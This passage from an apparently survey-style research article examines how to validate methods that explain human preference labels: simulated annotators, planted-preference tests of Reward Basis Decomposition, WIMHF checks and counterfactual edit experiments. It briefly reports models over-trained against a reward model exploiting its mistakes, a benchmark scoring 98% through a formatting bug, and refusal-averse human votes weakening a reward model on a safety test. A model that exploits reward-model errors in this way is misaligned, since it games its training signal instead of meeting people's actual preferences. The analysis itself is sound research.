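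*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes a similar point about AI annotators with a simulated drug study. One annotator is accurate overall but misses 3% of positive outcomes among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones. If the true rate of positive outcomes were 50% in both groups, this annotator would report 48.5% for treated patients and 35% for untreated ones, and the drug would appear to have an effect.

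### Simulated labelers with human-like errors

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers that make several kinds of mistakes. A teacher compares two clips of a simulated robot, using a known reward function. Lee and colleagues started with a perfect teacher and changed one thing at a time:

- One teacher chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- Another reverses 10% of its answers.
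- A short-sighted teacher gives less weight to earlier moments, so an event ten steps before the end of a clip counts for about a third as much as one at the end.
- Two others declare a tie when the clips are close, or skip a pair when neither clip shows the desired behavior.

The two training algorithms did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs. Both often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong answers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs were more useful than perfect labels.

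These teachers are a good model for testing preference-explanation methods. A tester could simulate a labeler who pays most attention to the end of a long response, or one who skips pairs with two bad responses. But Lee and colleagues based the errors on general ideas about human behavior and didn't measure how often people make them. Researchers still use the design. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% or 28% of its simulated labels to make them more like human labels. As the example with padded responses shows, simulated errors can occur at a realistic rate and still differ from the errors people make.

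*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared its simulation with people. The researchers created 13 simulated annotators from several LLMs and prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels used for training. Before the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The simulation also ranked language models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only models the researchers had trained.

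Their most useful result is that two simulations can agree with people equally often and still lead to different conclusions. A simpler simulation, in which GPT-4 labeled everything with a single prompt, agreed with people about 65% of the time, as the 13 noisy annotators did. When models train for too long against a reward model, they start to exploit its mistakes, and people like their responses less. This happened with human labels and with the noisy annotators, but not with the single-prompt labels. Dubois and colleagues suspect that single-prompt GPT-4 was too consistent. On their measure of variability, people scored 0.35, the noisy annotators 0.43 and single-prompt GPT-4 only 0.1.

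More realistic simulated labels weren't better for every purpose. People preferred a model trained on the noisy simulation to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the starting model, 50% for a model trained on GPT-4's labels, and 55% for one trained on human labels.

### Replacing the simulation with people

Later studies collected human labels for tasks previously tested with simulated teachers. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labeled clips themselves and compared three ways of learning a reward from the labels. Their own method did well with both human and simulated labels, but the two older methods did significantly worse with human labels. On a set of maze tasks with human labels, the new method scored 49 and the older ones scored 20 and 24.

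Human and simulated labels often disagreed. The simulated teacher added up the reward at each moment, while a person could see that a robot was heading in the right direction. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated teachers "can generate misleading information".

Methods don't always do better with simulated labels than with human ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with simulated labels. *MENTOR* (2024) found that robots learned about equally fast from human and synthetic labels, even though the labels differed by 10% to 20%. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score was 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with human teachers, but on one walking task the scores were 108 and 91.

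All these studies measure how well a robot performs. A robot can learn to walk from labels even if nobody understands the reasons behind them, so similar scores from human and simulated labels are weak evidence that a method would explain both kinds of choices equally well.

Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested something closer to a preference-explanation method in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. Their system summarized articles and adapted to a user's edits, which tailored the summaries to a particular audience. One version kept a written list of the user's inferred preferences, and another used past edits as examples. When GPT-4o played the user, these two versions improved after one article and then stopped improving. With 30 human users, only the version with the written list improved between the first article and the last.

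That success may be misleading, because everyone in the group seemed to be only cutting sentences. The group had only eight members, and Gröner and Chiou had excluded more than half of the people who finished the study, mostly for rushing or not editing the first summary. There is clearer evidence that people and GPT-4o edited differently. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (words or parts of words) after people edited them and 157 after GPT-4o did. A method tuned on the simulated users would have learned little about the human preference for brevity.

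Models newer than GPT-4o also struggle to imitate particular people. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) asked models to predict individual learners' ratings. For many models, the correlation with the real ratings was about 0.1. Giving models examples of a learner's ratings improved their predictions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash then reached 0.479, the highest correlation in the study. An LLM playing 60 different people may therefore produce 60 consistent characters who don't resemble the particular people it was asked to imitate.

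### AI labels and Arena votes

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash's choice of the better response with the human vote on 155,577 pairs from Arena, leaving out ties and longer conversations. The two matched 68% of the time.

This figure alone doesn't show how similar their reasons are. If Gemini and the voters followed the same principle and each made random errors on 20% of pairs, they would agree 68% of the time. They would agree just as often if neither made errors but they followed unrelated principles on 64% of pairs. Gemini would be a good stand-in for a human labeler only in the first case.

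Driss and colleagues also found that reward models trained on 45,000 human labels predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on 110,000 labels from Gemini. This could be because Gemini's labels reflect different principles, but overconfidence alone might also explain it. Gemini's labels are probably more consistent than those of thousands of voters, which could make a model trained on them too confident, and the measure they used penalizes confident mistakes.

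Running WIMHF on both sets of labels could help settle the question. WIMHF would find the same features in both cases, so only the coefficients could differ. If the voters differ from Gemini only in making more random errors, their coefficients should all be smaller by about the same factor. A feature that voters like and Gemini dislikes would be evidence that their principles differ.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

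Some researchers have tested the same method on planted and human preferences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, published in November, wanted to separate what a population has in common from what varies between individuals. Their method, RBD, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the following score for user $u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

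Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, and $V$ is a small set of directions in that space. All users share the weights $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one shared direction, so comparing accuracy with and without the $\delta_u$ terms shows how much they contribute.

The test of whether RBD could find personal preferences used 60 invented personas. Each likes some of ten features, such as confidence or formatting, and dislikes others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, and all the personas judged responses from this common pool. If each persona had judged only responses written for it, one shared direction could have predicted the labels by detecting those responses. The personas made 14,400 choices, and in 37% of the distinct pairs they disagreed about which response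 was better.

On prompts that RBD hadn't seen, the accuracy in one split of the data was:

| Direction used for each persona | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The existing reward model's | 0.48 |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 0.52 |
| A direction fitted to that persona | 0.91 |
| The planted direction | 1.00 |

Over four random seeds, a persona's own direction outperformed another persona's by an average of 0.40. However, predicting the choices was easier than identifying which persona made them. In tests that varied persona similarity, RBD matched about half of the personas to another persona's planted direction.

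The personas were also unusually easy to model. Their preferences were directions in the same embedding space that RBD searches, so the test was close to an inverse crime. The personas made no errors, and Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs on which a persona was nearly indifferent.

They therefore ran a second test with embeddings of real PRISM responses. They chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and added a signal that favored one end for half the users and the other end for the rest. With 15 pairs per user, RBD's accuracy rose from 0.54 without the signal to 0.83 with it. Again, personal directions did much better than a single shared one (0.88 versus 0.57).

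On the original human data, the personal terms didn't help. In Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Weakening the penalty that keeps them small made no difference, nor did looking only at users with at least 200 pairs. For new users, learning personal terms from 5 to 50 pairs never beat using the shared direction. The personal terms showed no reliable benefit in PRISM either. The shared direction did help in Community Alignment, where it predicted choices about three percentage points more accurately than the existing reward model.

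Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method. The code stored preferred responses as plain text but put brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so LoRe could distinguish them by punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%. Shuffling the labels before this formatting step would have exposed the problem, because accuracy would have stayed near 98% with random labels.

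### What a positive control rules out

Without the positive controls, RBD's failure to find personal preferences in human data could have meant that RBD doesn't work or that 15 pairs per user are too few. The PRISM test makes both explanations unlikely for a strong signal like the planted one. If PRISM users had formed two groups with opposite preferences that strong, RBD would almost certainly have found them.

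How weak a preference RBD can detect is unknown. The smallest added signal was half as long as the median difference between two response embeddings. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the part of a difference that lies along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so the added signal was about 32 times larger than that part. Natural differences along a meaningful direction, such as confidence, are probably larger than along a random one, but the added signal was still strong. Making it eight times stronger barely changed the accuracy, which suggests that RBD could also detect a weaker signal.

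The researchers can fix this by adding signals of many strengths, starting close to zero, and finding the weakest one that RBD detects reliably. They could then conclude that the human data contain no personal preference of the planted kind above that strength, which is more useful than reporting only that RBD found nothing.

The same data contain evidence of a weak personal preference. Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment annotator a separate coefficient for one feature, whether a response uses paragraphs instead of lists. They used up to 16 of each annotator's conversations, which raised the AUC on that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. RBD had to infer how users differ, whereas Movva and colleagues had already identified the feature on which annotators disagreed most.

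A preference like this can be real and still have little effect on accuracy. If paragraphs determine the choice in 10% of pairs and 18% of annotators go against the majority, a perfect personal model would gain only 1.8 percentage points. Mistakes in the other personal estimates could easily cancel that out.

A positive control also can't rule out preferences whose form is different from the planted ones. Someone might want bullet points for recipes and paragraphs for personal advice, which a single direction may not capture. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these embeddings and datasets.

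### Checks that need no planted answer

Researchers can also test an explanation directly on human data. Movva and colleagues checked WIMHF in three ways, first by testing how well its features predicted people's choices. Across seven datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data. The features kept 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing. So they capture much of what is predictable, but a feature can predict a choice without being the reason for it.

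The comparison with annotators' written explanations comes closer to testing their reasons. The match rate was 60.4% for active features and 33.3% for inactive ones. Every feature matched at least 32 of the 5,000 explanations, so the result doesn't come from just a few common features.

However, the inactive features are a rather weak baseline. Active features describe how the two responses differ, and an annotator's explanation usually mentions such a difference, so the features could match the explanation even if WIMHF didn't identify which differences mattered. A stricter baseline would use the same pairs but have someone write a plausible reason for choosing the *rejected* response. If the active features matched those invented reasons nearly as often, the 60.4% would mostly show that WIMHF describes the responses well.

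For the last check, three outside machine-learning researchers rated the 47 features that significantly predicted choices in five of the datasets. They considered all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. This is good evidence that people can use the descriptions, but a false explanation can also be clear and plausible. Mixing in features that don't predict the labels, without telling the raters which ones, would show whether they can distinguish them from features that do.

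Movva and colleagues also tested whether their features explain what a model learns from the data. WIMHF had found that Arena voters strongly dislike refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of this feature, the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test (random guessing gives 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. This is strong evidence that those labels affect the model's safety, regardless of why the voters chose as they did.

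Another option is to ask the people who made the choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on choosing movies. Participants saw a written profile of their inferred preferences and could correct it. Their corrections improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen. At least in these two settings, then, people can supply accurate information about their preferences that a method missed.

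People's approval of a constitution is, on its own, weaker evidence that it explains their choices. Bell and colleagues found that people strongly preferred a constitution based on written reasons and values over one from ICAI. People may approve of a constitution because it describes how they would like to choose, even if they choose differently in practice.

### Editing responses and asking again

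The most direct way to test whether a feature affects people's choices is to change it. A researcher takes a pair, edits one feature of one response, and randomly assigns people to see either the original pair or the edited one. The effect of the edit is

$$P(\text{response wins} \mid \text{edited}) - P(\text{response wins} \mid \text{original}).$$

Because each person sees a randomly chosen version, differences between people can't explain a consistent gap between versions. With about 400 choices for each version, a researcher has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

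WIMHF found that Community Alignment annotators tend to reject responses about environmental sustainability. A researcher could remove the sustainability advice to test whether it lowers a response's chance of winning. To find out why, the researcher could replace it with equally irrelevant advice, such as advice about luxury hotels. If the response wins just as rarely as it did with the sustainability advice, people probably object to irrelevant advice in general. The researcher should also include prompts that ask about sustainability, because the effect might disappear or reverse there.

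Changing only one feature is hard, since cutting the advice also makes the response shorter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes prompts designed to control such edits. An LLM compares two responses on a list of attributes, judging content rather than style, then changes one response to match a target. As with planted pairs, the same LLM should rewrite both versions. People who don't know the study's purpose should then check that the feature changed and that little else did.

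This experiment requires new human choices, because an AI judge might react to the edit differently from a person. None of the three checks that Movva and colleagues ran on their features was such an experiment. Wojtowicz and colleagues collected new data from people, but their participants edited descriptions of their preferences, not the options they were choosing between.

Even a successful edit wouldn't show what someone was thinking, because length could change a person's choices without their noticing. An average can also hide opposite reactions, for example if most annotators preferred lists and 18% preferred paragraphs. Some people should therefore judge enough edited pairs to show their individual preferences.

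A set of these experiments could also serve as a partial answer key for human data, based on people's choices instead of planted principles. If researchers measured the effects of 20 edits and found that some changed people's choices and others didn't, they could run ICAI and WIMHF on ordinary choices from the same population and see which of the 20 features each method reports.
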